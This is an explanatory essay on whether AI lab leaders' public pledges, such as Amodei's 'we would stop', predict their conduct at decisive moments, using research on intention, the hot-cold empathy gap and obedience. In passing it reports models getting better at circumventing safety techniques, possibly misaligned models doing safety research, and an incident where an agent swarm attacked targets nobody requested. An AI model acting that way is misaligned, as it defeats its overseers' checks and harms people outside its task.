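# Predicting how AI lab leaders will act at decisive moments from what they say now

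## From a statement to a forecast: what has to be true

Frontier labs are the companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and which he founded with Greg Brockman and others. Koray Kavukcuoglu has run Alphabet's Google DeepMind since August 2026, when its co-founder Demis Hassabis moved to other posts. Leaders and staff at these companies often say in public that their systems may become dangerous, and some add that they would then pause training, refuse an order, resign or speak out. Since nobody can observe in advance whether they will, a forecaster has to work from their statements, their record so far, and extensive psychological research on how well people predict their own conduct.

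A stated commitment is any public or recorded statement by a person or company about what they will do. Amodei (2026) made one on 30 November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which argues for slowing AI development and against halting it. He wrote that stopping or pausing was "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build AI first, because AI has great benefits, and because he believes it is possible to build AI safely. He added the commitment in parentheses after the last reason: "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

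A forecaster can conclude less from this than it first seems, because the trigger is a belief. Anthropic could keep its word and still train a model that nobody can make safe, as long as the people in charge believed that they could. A high estimate of the danger is not enough to trigger the commitment either. Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, and the company has carried on. He would have to reach the much stronger conclusion that no choice of methods and pace could make the technology safe.

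An earlier argument from the same company also weakens the sentence as a forecast. Quartz (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic said a pause by a single lab would change who leads the field without creating the broader deliberation the moment requires. The two positions are compatible, since the June argument concerned an immediate pause by a lab that still thought safe AI was possible. But Anthropic could make the same argument if it lost that belief, and its rivals would presumably still be training models.

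That day would be a decisive moment: a choice with large and hard-to-reverse effects, made under time pressure, where the chooser stands to lose a great deal by keeping a commitment. The prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026, before selling shares to the public, gives some idea of how much a lab could lose. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the core business plan is recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI models to build better ones, and that the company claims it will lose to its rivals without it. He puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Most of what the labs announce is far smaller than a full stop, including the 2026 training delays at OpenAI in August (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model*) and at Anthropic in November.

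### Kinds of statement

How much an outsider can learn from a statement about the future depends on what kind of statement it is. Some are forecasts that speakers make about themselves. In its prospectus, Anthropic tells investors that its models have become better at circumventing some safety techniques, and that its ability to measure how aligned they are (roughly, how far they pursue the goals their developers intend) "may decline as a result". This is a prediction based on evidence rather than a plan, and an outsider with the same evidence could make it too. Executives seldom talk about their own choices in this way. A chief executive could sensibly put the chance of her company keeping its own safety rules at 60%, but saying so publicly would make headlines.

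Intentions are much more common. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic will adopt an experimental waiting period of 14 days between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models. A forecaster learns from this that a plan exists today. The people who hold it may revise it when their reasons change, and the word "experimental" is a warning that they might.

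A promise gives other people a claim on the speaker, so breaking it is harder than changing one's mind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed that every frontier lab take in embedded evaluators, outside inspectors with ongoing, employee-like access who check whether the lab follows its own safety practices. He wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing to this step now", and his November essay reports that the company has begun working with such evaluators. This counts in Anthropic's favour, but it is only weak evidence that the company would stop altogether, because the first steps came within about three months of the promise, with nothing resembling a decisive moment in between.

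A written policy commits an organisation and can outlast the person who drafted it, but it can also be revised. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers catastrophic risk, once included a commitment that the company "will pause training until" safeguards were in place if capabilities crossed certain thresholds. Anthropic dropped that rule in February 2026. The quoted wording comes from *Longitudinal review*, an anonymous page critical of the company. An onlooker can learn a company's current procedure from a written policy, but how hard that procedure would be to change is a separate question.

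Lab leaders also make recommendations to others. On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they want the labs to agree on those limits, with safeguards in place before each step up. EconoTimes' *Altman Says AI Training Requires an Extremely Strong Case for Human Control* (2026) reports that early that month Altman had told the United Nations Security Council that developers should defer training a model unless they could make an "extremely strong" case for human control. Both statements indicate what OpenAI would accept if everyone had to accept it, but not what it will do if nobody else agrees.

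One document can mix several kinds of statement. Amodei's September essay makes a promise about evaluators at Anthropic and also calls on governments to require them of its rivals. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as separating the two: Anthropic will accept evaluators on its own, but the rest of its programme of "pacing" (deliberately slowing capabilities so that safety work can keep up) has to cover the whole industry. Other statements are hard to classify. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reported Altman's September statement that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves. This expresses a standard but names no act that anyone could later check. AI Lab Watch, a project that keeps a list of the labs' commitments, has urged them to distinguish explaining their plans from making binding commitments. It also suggests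 conditional commitments, triggered by warning signs or by assurance that all the other frontier labs will do the same.

### Predicting and deciding

"We would stop" could be a forecast or an intention, and you can't tell which from the grammar. *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31* illustrates this with the sentence "I am going to fail this exam". A student who has not studied might say it as a prediction, while one who plans to hand in a blank page might say it to announce that plan.

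In *Intention*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) distinguishes estimates of the future from expressions of intention by the reasons that would justify them. An estimate needs evidence about what is likely, while an expression of intention needs reasons why the thing would be good to bring about. She also imagines a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him, writing down what goes into the basket. If a list doesn't match the basket, the detective corrects his list, while the shopper changes what is in the basket, as Thompson (1998) explains in *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)*. Anscombe also notes that a statement of intention in the future tense can be false because the speaker is lying, or because the speaker means it but doesn't carry it out. Asking only whether a lab leader is honest checks for lying but not for failure to follow through.

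The second way is the subject of Berislav Marušić's book *Evidence and Agency* (2015), which asks how a person can sincerely promise to do something while having evidence that they may well not do it. In *Agency and Evidence*, Marušić and Schwenkler add numbers to the recurring example of a marathon. Suppose a lottery allots the starting places, a runner has an 80% chance of getting one, and, given a place and no bad luck, there is an 80% chance that she runs. A well-informed bookmaker would offer the same odds on both events, but the runner cannot treat them the same way. The lottery is out of her hands, so she makes her plans conditional on it. Running is up to her, and a decision to run on condition that she runs decides nothing. If she consults the odds anyway, she ends up holding that she will run, though there is a 20% chance that she won't, which Marušić and Schwenkler call an incoherent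 view of the future. She should instead take the difficulty seriously by asking whether the race is worth the effort and how she ought to train for it.

They add that the runner's decision can be conditional on her ankle being sound, because an injury would give her a reason not to run, but not on her still feeling like it, because wanting to stay in bed would give her no reason. This distinction matters for AI companies because their commitments often carry an escape clause, a stated condition under which the commitment lapses, for instance when a less careful rival is ahead. Much of the disagreement over such clauses is about whether a rival's lead is a reason to drop the commitment, like the injury, or only a temptation, like wanting to stay in bed. Vague wording makes this harder to settle afterwards. Marušić (2017), in *What's wrong with promising to try?*, argues that when an act is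 entirely up to us, a promise merely to try is always wrong, because it presents what may be a choice as a matter of circumstances beyond our control. If a company promises to try to pause and then does not, outsiders may never find out whether it was unable or unwilling.

This gives lab leaders a fair objection to anyone who grades their words as forecasts. Amodei may be telling readers what Anthropic has resolved to do because it would be right, and a reader who responds with a percentage is answering a different question. Estimating the odds may even be a mistake. In an interview with 3:16 AM, Marušić credits Sartre and Strawson with showing why we should not look at people, ourselves or others, as objects of prediction. People also need to be able to resolve to do things they will probably fail at, or nobody would quit smoking.

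A legislator deciding whether to rely on voluntary restraint, or an engineer deciding whether to work at Anthropic, cannot make the company stop by resolving that it will. They still have to estimate what it will do, as they would estimate the outcome of a lottery. Marušić and Schwenkler concede much of this. They compare the runner to someone who does a long calculation correctly but has evidence that people like her often slip, and so does not know that her answer is right. In the same way, a 20% chance of not running can prevent the runner from knowing that she will run, however good her reasons for deciding to. So a leader can be right to resolve to do something but still be wrong to feel certain of doing it. If the resolve then fails, an onlooker who treated the resolution as a certainty has made a forecasting error, but the leader has not.

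People making a resolution sometimes also need to see themselves as an onlooker would. A gambler who asks the casino to bar him has concluded from his own record that he is likely to gamble again, and has acted on that conclusion.

### The five premises

To get from "we would stop" to "they will stop", given that the dangerous situation arises, an onlooker has to assume all of the following:

1. The speaker is sincere.
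2. The speaker knows what they would do.
3. The speaker's values and beliefs will last until the moment comes.
4. The speaker will recognise that the condition holds.
5. The speaker will have the power to act.

The first question is whether the speaker is sincere, since people who run AI companies have a lot to gain from sounding careful. Amodei's essay came out less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut. In September he accused his own industry of dishonesty, saying "For too long the industry lied" about AI risks, a quote in the headline of CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) makes a milder charge against Amodei, that he "has to take this position" that competent work and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. Mowshowitz also thinks the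 prospectus downplays the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, which would mean that investors and readers of Amodei's essays are getting somewhat different pictures. None of this shows that Amodei doesn't mean what he wrote. People often believe what it suits them to believe, and by Mowshowitz's account Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company in the near term and sometimes doesn't.

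An honest speaker can still be wrong about himself. Amodei had time to revise his sentence, but when he has to act on it he may be frightened, exhausted and under pressure from investors. People who are calm tend to misjudge how they would choose under strong emotion, and vice versa. This is called the hot-cold empathy gap, and it applies to chief executives as much as to anyone. Asking him again while he is still calm may produce the same mistaken answer.

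Amodei is also a good example of how views change. In September 2026 he wrote that pausing or slowing AI "made little sense" in 2023, when the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. Studying alignment then would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he wrote that in the few months before the essay he had become convinced that the industry must slow down. His reasons were AI's growing part in building its own successors and an incident at OpenAI in which a swarm of agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He became more cautious and explained why, but a forecaster who had treated his views at the start of the year as fixed would have missed the change, and the next one might make him less cautious. For "We would stop" to come true as a forecast, a leader must lose the belief that safe AI is possible but keep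 the resolve to stop if that happens.

Recognising the condition could be the hardest part, and Anthropic comes close to admitting this in its prospectus. Besides warning about measuring alignment, the company says that Claude models increasingly perform its research, including safety research, and that misaligned behaviour could undermine that work. Staff would then be checking for misalignment partly with models that could themselves be misaligned. Well-informed people already disagree about how near the condition is. Eli Lifland, writing for a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, quotes the "we would stop" sentence in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) but rejects the passage around it. He argues that getting the risk very small requires many years of slowdown, and that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible.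 Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and he names no test result in the "we would stop" sentence that would change his mind. If-then commitments, which take the form "if a model can do X, safeguard Y must be in place, or we delay", are an attempt to fix this by having people argue about the trigger beforehand.

The last condition is that the speaker still has the power to act, which they may lose if they leave the job. *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) announced a reorganisation on 5 August 2026, and Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind (Nolan, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, 2026). He became the lab's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, while Kavukcuoglu took charge of the lab (Free Press Journal, *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul*, 2026). Anything Hassabis said he would do as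 chief executive is now, at best, a statement about how he would try to influence someone else.

Amodei's position looks more secure, although he does not hold it alone. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company generally elects and removes a majority of the directors. A separate company, whose members at the outset are Amodei and his six co-founders, holds 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests against its stated mission and the interests of the people its conduct affects. Mowshowitz reads this structure as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Outside shareholders would therefore find it hard to force Anthropic to keep training. But the "we" in "we would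 stop" includes seven founders, a board and a trust, and enough of them would have to lose faith in safe AI at around the same time. The government could also intervene, and Nolan lists possible nationalisation among the political risks of the business.

The arithmetic is unkind to long chains like this one. Write *p*₁ for the probability that the speaker is sincere, *p*₂ for the probability that they know what they would do given that they are sincere, and so on, each conditional on the ones before it. The probability that all five premises hold is then

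*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅.

With an invented value of 0.9 for each of the five premises, *P* is about 0.59, and with 0.8 it is about 0.33. This is the chance that the company stops in the way its leader described. The chance that it stops at all is higher, because a court or a staff revolt could force a stop even if the leader never meant what they said. The chance of a stop in any given year is lower than either figure suggests, because the condition may never arise. People most like to argue about whether Amodei means what he says, but the calculation shows that the answer would settle little. A forecaster who became certain that he does, and left the other four premises at 0.8, would raise *P* only from about 0.33 to 0.41.

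## Strong feeling: why calm people misjudge themselves

The hot-cold empathy gap is one reason Amodei could sincerely write "we would stop" and still not stop. George Loewenstein, a decision researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, developed the main theory behind it to explain behavior such as drug relapse, overeating and panic. Running an AI company is very different from these, so it isn't clear how much of the theory applies.

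### How feelings change what people want

In *Out of Control*, Loewenstein (1996) argues that "visceral factors" lead people to act against their own interests even when they are fully aware of doing so. These factors include drives such as hunger and thirst, emotions and moods, physical pain, and cravings. Each feels good or bad in itself (usually bad) and also changes how much a person wants other things. Hunger, for example, is unpleasant and makes food more attractive. Unlike tastes, these states rise and fall with circumstances, sometimes within minutes, and do not permanently change what the person prefers.

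As a feeling such as hunger, pain or craving gets stronger, attention narrows to whatever would relieve it, and the person cares less about everything else. Cocaine users have reported that during a binge they stop caring about food, sleep, money and the people they love. The person also becomes less patient, but only about the thing they crave. Someone hungry may choose a small meal now over a better one tomorrow and still be as patient as before about money. Strong feelings also make people more selfish. Interrogators have long used sleeplessness, thirst and pain to make strong-willed prisoners betray their comrades.

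In this account, the effect of a feeling depends heavily on its intensity. A slightly sleepy person sensibly leaves work early. A sleepier one stays in bed and misses the morning's appointments. Someone sleepier still falls asleep at the wheel without deciding to.

A forecaster could live with all this if people saw it coming. Loewenstein claims that they don't, and puts the claim formally. Let *v*(*x*, *α*) be the value that a person actually places on an option *x* when a feeling has strength *α*, and let *v̂*(*x*, *α*) be the value they predicted beforehand. Take two situations, with the feeling stronger in the first (*α*′ > *α*), and suppose the person predicts that the options will be worth the same to them:

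*v̂*(*x*′, *α*′) = *v̂*(*x*, *α*).

Then, when the time comes,

*v*(*x*′, *α*′) > *v*(*x*, *α*).

A smoker who is trying to quit might expect one cigarette in a bar full of smokers to tempt her just as much as a whole packet at home. On Loewenstein's account, the cigarette in the bar will tempt her more than the packet.

He blames memory, because people can call up a face or a tune and in some sense see or hear it again, but hardly anyone can do this with pain. He cites Morley (1993), who asked people about a pain they had once had. 59% could recall at least something of the sensation, 41% could recall none, and nobody felt it again. He also cites Christensen-Szalanski (1984), who asked pregnant women whether they wanted anaesthesia during childbirth. A majority hoped to do without it, but most of them changed their minds once labour began, including women who had given birth before.

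Loewenstein makes an exception for feelings tied to a thought. Someone who remembers an insult can get angry about it again, but a mood with no particular object, such as sadness, is harder to summon.

*Changing Places* (Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2013), a review of the later research, adds that emotions alter judgement as well as desire. Anger, for instance, makes people more certain of their conclusions, and moods affect how they interpret ambiguous evidence. People barely notice either effect. If that holds for lab leaders, strong feeling could weaken their resolve to stop and also distort their judgement of whether ambiguous test results mean they should.

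### Errors in both directions

In a cold-to-hot error, a calm person fails to see how a strong feeling will affect their behavior. For example, smokers between cigarettes say they can quit whenever they like. In a hot-to-cold error, someone who has a strong feeling expects it to keep guiding their choices. Hungry people buy too many groceries, and people with their first hangover swear never to drink again.

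In *Exploring the Cold-to-Hot Empathy Gap in Smokers*, Sayette, Loewenstein and colleagues (2008) divided 98 smokers into three groups. One group predicted, while craving a cigarette, how much they would value smoking at a second session, where they would be craving again. Another made the same prediction while craving little, and a third only attended a high-craving session, for comparison. The low-craving group underestimated how much they would value smoking, and the craving group did not. All the participants smoked, so they already knew what craving felt like.

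Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, measured both directions. They offered 200 employees of banks, shops, a hospital and other workplaces in Amsterdam a free snack, to be delivered a week later. The employees chose either just after lunch or late in the afternoon, when most were hungry, and the snack would arrive at one of those same two times. They could choose fruit or an unhealthy snack, which meant chocolate, crisps or nuts. The shares who chose an unhealthy snack were as follows:

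| | Will be hungry at delivery | Will be full at delivery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hungry when choosing | 78% | 44% |
| Full when choosing | 56% | 26% |

Among people who would be hungry at delivery, those who chose on a full stomach asked for junk food less often than those who chose while hungry, a cold-to-hot gap of 22 percentage points. The hot-to-cold gap, in the right-hand column, is 18 points. People allowed for their future appetite, but not enough. Among those who chose after lunch, the share who asked for junk food was about twice as high when the snack would come late in the day.

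Read and van Leeuwen came back a week later and let everyone choose again. Of the people who had asked for fruit and were now hungry, 82% switched to an unhealthy snack, as did between 62% and 69% of those who were now full. Read and van Leeuwen do not count this as an empathy gap. Some of the people who switched had made their first choice while hungry, for a time when they would be hungry again, so they knew what the temptation would feel like. They seem to have expected their future selves to show self-control that they weren't willing to exercise on the spot. A lab leader could likewise understand how frightening a decisive moment would be, sincerely resolve to stop, and then not stop, so better self-knowledge would help with only part of the problem.

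People make the same errors about others. Van Boven and colleagues argue in their review that we predict what someone else will do by imagining ourselves in their place and then adjusting for how they differ from us. In one of their experiments, they offered some students $5 to dance alone to Rick James's "Super Freak" in front of a large audience, and asked others in the room to imagine getting the offer. Of those imagining it, 31% said they would dance, but only 8% of those with the real offer agreed to. Both groups also estimated the chance that another student with the real offer would accept. Those imagining the offer said 36%, and those who had it still said 31%, though most of them had refused.

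Someone reading Amodei's essay at a desk and wondering whether the pledge is believable will probably imagine being in his position, and will tend to overestimate their own courage for the same reason that he might. The reader's impression is therefore a poor check on Amodei's prediction. It may be a better check when the reader feels little in common with him. In a study by O'Brien and Ellsworth (2012), described by Van Boven and colleagues, people standing outdoors in a Michigan winter thought a lost hiker would suffer more from the cold than people indoors did, but this difference disappeared when the hiker had opposite politics.

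### The illusion of courage

Most of these experiments concern bodily drives. *The Illusion of Courage in Self-Predictions* (Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2012) reports the ones closest to a public act of restraint, which concern embarrassment. It links anxiety about embarrassment to people's silence about policies they dislike and their failure to disobey authority.

In the first experiment, researchers offered 61 students $2 to tell the class a funny story in five days' time. Of the 30 who answered in an ordinary state of mind, 10 said yes. Five days later, with the performance about to start, 4 of the 30 were willing. Everyone who changed their mind backed out, so all 4 must have come from the 10 who had said yes. The students overestimated their courage by a factor of two and a half, but a yes was still informative, because none of the 20 who had said no came forward.

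The other 31 students answered just after watching 82 seconds of *The Shining*, a horror film. Only 2 of them said yes, and none was willing when the day came. The fear from the film had nothing to do with telling a funny story, but it seems to have made them more aware of how nervous they would be. Van Boven and colleagues admit that so few people said yes that there was little room to detect overconfidence. The overconfident calm group also produced four storytellers while the frightened group produced none, so making people realistic about their courage may leave fewer of them committed to doing anything brave.

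In a second experiment, 207 students either received or imagined an offer, again of $2, to dance alone for three minutes to James Brown's "Sex Machine". Of those with a real offer, 3% accepted. Of those who imagined the offer, 33% said they would accept, compared with 12% of those who imagined it after watching a frightening or infuriating film clip. The average price students named was about $33 for a real performance, $9 for an imagined one, and $17 for an imagined one after a film clip. Fear and anger reduced the error but did not remove it. Van Boven and colleagues suspect that no film stirs up as much feeling as the real prospect of dancing.

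Feeling good, by contrast, appears to make people predict that they will be braver. The team asked 48 people at a university gym whether they would dance for $5, and 50% of those about to exercise said yes, compared with 79% of those who had just finished. Exercise lowers anxiety and raises confidence. Nobody had to dance, so the experiment shows only that more people predicted they would, though it is hard to believe that their courage rose too.

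People sometimes underestimate how bold they will be. In an experiment by Sherman (1980), they underestimated how willing they would be to sing "The Star-Spangled Banner" over the telephone. Van Boven and colleagues point out that a telephone is more anonymous than a classroom, and that Sherman's callers asked for a favour and offered no money. Either difference might explain why Sherman's result differs from theirs.

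### Why having been through it does not help much

Having been through crises before may not help lab leaders much in predicting how they will react to the next one. Nordgren, van der Pligt and van Harreveld (2006), in *Visceral Drives in Retrospect*, found that people misread the effect of strong feelings on their own past behaviour too. Loran Nordgren gives the details in his University of Amsterdam doctoral thesis, *Thinking about Feeling* (2007).

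Forty students took a memory test with one arm in a bucket of ice water. The pain lowered their scores compared with those of a group who had an arm in room-temperature water. Ten minutes later, the experimenters told all forty that they had done badly and asked them why. Half put their arm back in the ice water while they answered, and they rated the cold as a bigger influence than the rest did (5.4 on average, against 4.4). The students who were now comfortable blamed their own abilities and effort more.

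In another experiment, 148 students judged how far tiredness explained a fictional student's poor work. Students tired by a memory exercise gave tiredness more weight than rested students did. Telling people to answer as if they were in the other state made no detectable difference. Nordgren concedes that these studies can't show who was right, since people in pain may exaggerate its effects. Even so, a leader who once gave way under pressure might later, when calm, blame bad advice or a weakness since corrected, and expect to do better next time.

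People who overrate their self-control also take fewer precautions, which Nordgren calls the restraint bias. In a field experiment, he approached people on their way into or out of a cafeteria and let each choose one of seven snacks. Anyone who returned it uneaten a week later would get four euros and could keep the snack. Hungry people tended to pick something they liked a little less, which made it easier to resist, while people who had just eaten picked a favourite. 60% of the hungry group brought the snack back, compared with 39% of the others. Nordgren did not randomly assign people to the two groups, and the difference falls just short of statistical significance. The overall figure is more useful to a forecaster. All 79 people in the analysis had said they intended to return the snack, and 39 did.

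Tired students in the same series planned to leave 53% of their studying to the last week of the semester, while rested ones planned to leave 59%. Sexually aroused men who were considering three weeks of abstinence for money agreed to a larger fine for failing than unaroused men did. In both cases, the people experiencing the feeling trusted themselves less and planned accordingly. Loewenstein notes that someone who fails to predict how painful it will be to get up may not see the need to put the alarm clock across the room, even when nothing else would get them out of bed. By the same logic, a chief executive who is confident of stopping when the time comes has little reason to set up anything that would force them to stop.

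The evidence conflicts on whether a realistic drill would help. Nordgren found that hungry people were no better than anyone else at appreciating tiredness, which suggests that experiencing one feeling doesn't help people appreciate another. But in experiments by Van Boven and colleagues, fear and anger about unrelated things made people more realistic about embarrassment. Nordgren allows that closely related states might be an exception, and fear is at least similar to stage fright, though anger is harder to explain this way. A rehearsal that involved real public embarrassment would presumably teach executives more than one that only kept them up late.

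### How solid the findings are

The gap has turned up with hunger, thirst, pain, craving, embarrassment and ownership, which is reassuring. But most of these studies are conceptual replications, which test the same idea with a different design, and Loewenstein, Van Boven or Nordgren worked on most of the experiments above. None of them worked on the Michigan winter study, which came out as the theory predicts.

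Many of the samples are small, but the contrast between the 33% of students who imagined they would dance and the 3% who agreed to is too large to attribute to chance. The evidence that a frightening film corrects the error is weaker. Van Boven and colleagues did not check whether the films frightened or angered anyone, and when they tried again with 82 students, the difference (12% willing to dance after the film, 28% before it) was marginally significant. According to Replication Index, a website on the reliability of research, Tyner and colleagues (2026) found that only about half of originally significant claims held up when other researchers repeated the work. That figure isn't specific to the empathy gap, but it is a reason not to rely on any one of these experiments.

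There is much weaker evidence for a related theory, "ego depletion", which holds that self-control draws on a limited supply, so people who have just used a lot of it are more likely to give in. *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* reports a test in 36 laboratories with 3,531 participants, which found a tiny effect (0.06 standard deviations) that was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The theory is therefore a poor basis for arguing that exhausted executives will break their promises because they have run out of willpower. They may still break them because they badly want the crisis to be over, which is closer to Loewenstein's idea.

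### Do lab leaders decide in a hot state?

The participants in these studies were smokers, students, office workers and people at a gym. Their choices involved cigarettes, snacks, mugs and a few dollars, mostly within a week. Applying the findings to the leaders of AI companies is extrapolation, and there are decent reasons to think the findings don't generalize that far.

A lab considering whether to halt its main project can take weeks to decide, which gives strong feelings time to fade. Loewenstein notes that this fading is presumably why high-pressure salespeople insist on an answer the same day. The decision also passes through many hands, and Anthropic's founders, directors and trustees are unlikely all to be at their most frightened or angry at the same time. They are also unlikely to be in pain or craving a drug. Loewenstein says people handle mild feelings quite sensibly, so his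 theory predicts little trouble if a decisive moment brings on only a steady, manageable worry.

But some of the relevant feelings don't need a racing pulse and don't wear off in a few days. The clearest case is the pain of losing something one already has. Van Boven and colleagues gave coffee mugs to some people and not others. Owners wanted an average of $5.78 to part with their mugs, but people without one guessed that owners would want $4.18. In a later version, buyers' agents had $10 to spend and kept the change if the owner accepted their offer. They bid so low that only a quarter of their offers succeeded, though a bid of $8 would have succeeded three times in four. Giving agents their own mug raised their average bid from $5.36 to $6.24.

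Amodei already has the company he would be putting at risk, so he is like the mug owners in the experiments, and his present guess may be fairly good. Promises that leaders make before they have much to lose are more worrying. Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023 and dropped the commitment to pause training in February 2026, when it was a far larger business. That fits the mug experiments, but a calm change of mind or ordinary commercial pressure would explain it just as well.

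Humiliation is the other strong candidate. A leader who stopped would in effect be announcing that the company could not make its product safe, while rivals carried on and investors asked questions. Loewenstein's exception for feelings that people can easily imagine does not seem to apply here. Van Boven and colleagues chose to test embarrassment partly because it is so easy to imagine, and they still found the gap when people faced an audience of classmates.

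A big decision can take weeks and still be made by tired people at four in the morning. Loewenstein observes that labour negotiations often run round the clock as a strike deadline approaches, although the last sessions rarely produce new information. He suggests that both sides may know they will concede more readily when agreeing lets them sleep. The negotiators are professionals working in teams, so this example is closer to a boardroom than a smoker's craving is. However, his explanation is a guess, and he offers no data.

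These findings suggest that leaders probably overestimate how willing they would be to do something publicly embarrassing and expensive, and that neither experience nor sincerity protects them much. The 33% and 3% from the dancing experiment can't tell us how much to discount Amodei's word, because those students had thought about the matter for a minute, while he has presumably thought about it for years.

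The feelings discussed so far, such as fear of losing or anger at a rival, would keep a lab training. Fear of the system itself would push the other way. Loewenstein notes that people buy more earthquake insurance just after an earthquake, when the objective risk is if anything at a low point, and he attributes this to anxiety. A lab leader might likewise pause more readily after a bad incident than any calm statement suggested. Altman has said that a 2026 breach was the first he felt "viscerally". Before an accident, the fear of being overtaken is probably stronger, because vivid images provoke strong emotion and a competitor's new model is easier to picture than a future loss of control, which for most people is still an abstract argument.

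Promises that leaders make when frightened can weaken as the fear passes, which is the opposite of the problem with promises they make when calm. Someone with a hangover may sincerely swear off drink, then drink again by the weekend once the headache has gone. Amodei gave an incident at OpenAI as one of his reasons for calling for a slowdown in September 2026. If alarm was part of what moved him, some of his resolve could fade with it, even if every argument in the essay is as good as when he published it.

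## Authority, offence and rivalry: what people say they would do and what they do

A lab leader at a decisive moment would have to deal with other people as well as strong feelings. Investors might want the next model, colleagues might insist that it is safe, and a rival might be weeks from releasing its own. Psychologists have staged smaller encounters like these, involving an unethical order, an insult or a tough opponent. Like the dancing experiments, most of these studies compare a group that imagines the situation with a group that faces it. The gap between the groups shows how far off predictions are on average, but not which individuals predicted wrongly.

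### Unethical orders

In the early 1960s the Yale psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers that they were helping with research on punishment and memory. Each had to give a "learner" in another room an electric shock for every wrong answer, raising the voltage each time, up to 450 volts. The learner was an accomplice and the shocks were fake. In the version Milgram published in 1963, 26 of 40 men (65%) gave the maximum shock, even though the learner had pounded on the wall and then stopped answering.

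Milgram also described the procedure to 110 psychiatrists, students and other adults and asked when they would stop. In *Obedience to Authority* (1974), he reports that all of them expected to defy the experimenter before the end. They expected most other people to defy him too. According to *On the dynamics of disobedience* (Bocchiaro and Zimbardo, 2017), the psychiatrists predicted that 1% of people would obey fully.

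Gina Perry and colleagues (2020) examined an unpublished analysis by Milgram's research assistant and found that participants who were sure the learner was in pain were more likely to stop. The 65% obedience rate therefore probably overstates how many people would knowingly torture a stranger. It also comes from only one version of the experiment. Obedience rose to 92% when participants had just watched someone else go to the maximum, and fell to 10% when they had watched others rebel.

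Later researchers could not repeat Milgram's whole procedure for ethical reasons, but partial replications gave similar results. Jerry Burger (2009) stopped the session just after 150 volts, when the learner first demands to be let out, and found 70% of participants ready to continue, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's equivalent version. In Poland, Dariusz Doliński and colleagues (2017) found that 72 of 80 participants pressed all ten switches they were asked to press.

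Researchers also disagree about why people went along. Burger and colleagues noticed that nobody continued after the experimenter's bluntest prompt, which told them they had no other choice. Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher take this as evidence that Milgram's participants continued more to help with science they believed in than to obey orders. If they are right, the experiment is more relevant to AI companies, where many people believe in the mission but few take orders from someone like the experimenter.

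An experiment by Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Paul van Lange (2012), *To Defy or Not to Defy*, is closer to office life. A researcher in Amsterdam told students that an earlier study of sensory deprivation had caused panic and hallucinations, and asked them to write an enthusiastic message recruiting fellow students for another one. They could refuse, and they could also report him by putting a form in a mailbox for the university's research committee. The predictions came from 138 students who read a description, and 149 others faced the actual request:

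| | Predicted | Actual |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Write the message | 3.6% | 76.5% |
| Refuse | 31.9% | 14.1% |
| Report the researcher | 64.5% | 9.4% |

The researcher in this experiment asked people only for a few reassuring sentences, and the harm would come later, to strangers. An AI company is far more likely to ask its staff for something like that than for anything resembling Milgram's shocks.

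Bocchiaro and Zimbardo repeated the test in Palermo with 100 students in each group. Of those who read about the request, 86% said they would refuse, but 21% of those who received it refused. These students had already been paid €4 and could keep it if they left. The researcher even told them that he ranked his career above a person's safety.

The comparison is imperfect because, as Bocchiaro and Zimbardo point out, asking "What would you do?" may hint that something is wrong and that the reader ought to react. Students in the room got no such hint, and some may have seen writing the message as a favour to a pleasant man. But a lab leader who answers a journalist's question about pausing gets the same kind of hint, and may get none when deciding whether to pause.

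### Offensive remarks

Woodzicka and LaFrance (2001), in *Real Versus Imagined Gender Harassment*, staged job interviews. They advertised for a research assistant, and a male interviewer asked 25 of the women who applied whether they had a boyfriend, whether people found them desirable, and whether women should wear bras to work. Another 197 women read about the interview and predicted how they would respond. Some gave more than one response, so the columns add up to more than 100%:

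| Response | Imagined | Actual |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer and let it pass | 32% | 52% |
| Ask him to clarify | 6% | 20% |
| Ask why, or call the question irrelevant | 62% | 40% |
| Tell him off or say it is none of his business | 12% | 0% |
| Leave | 16% | 0% |
| Report him | 6% | 0% |
| Refuse to answer at least one question | 68% | 0% |

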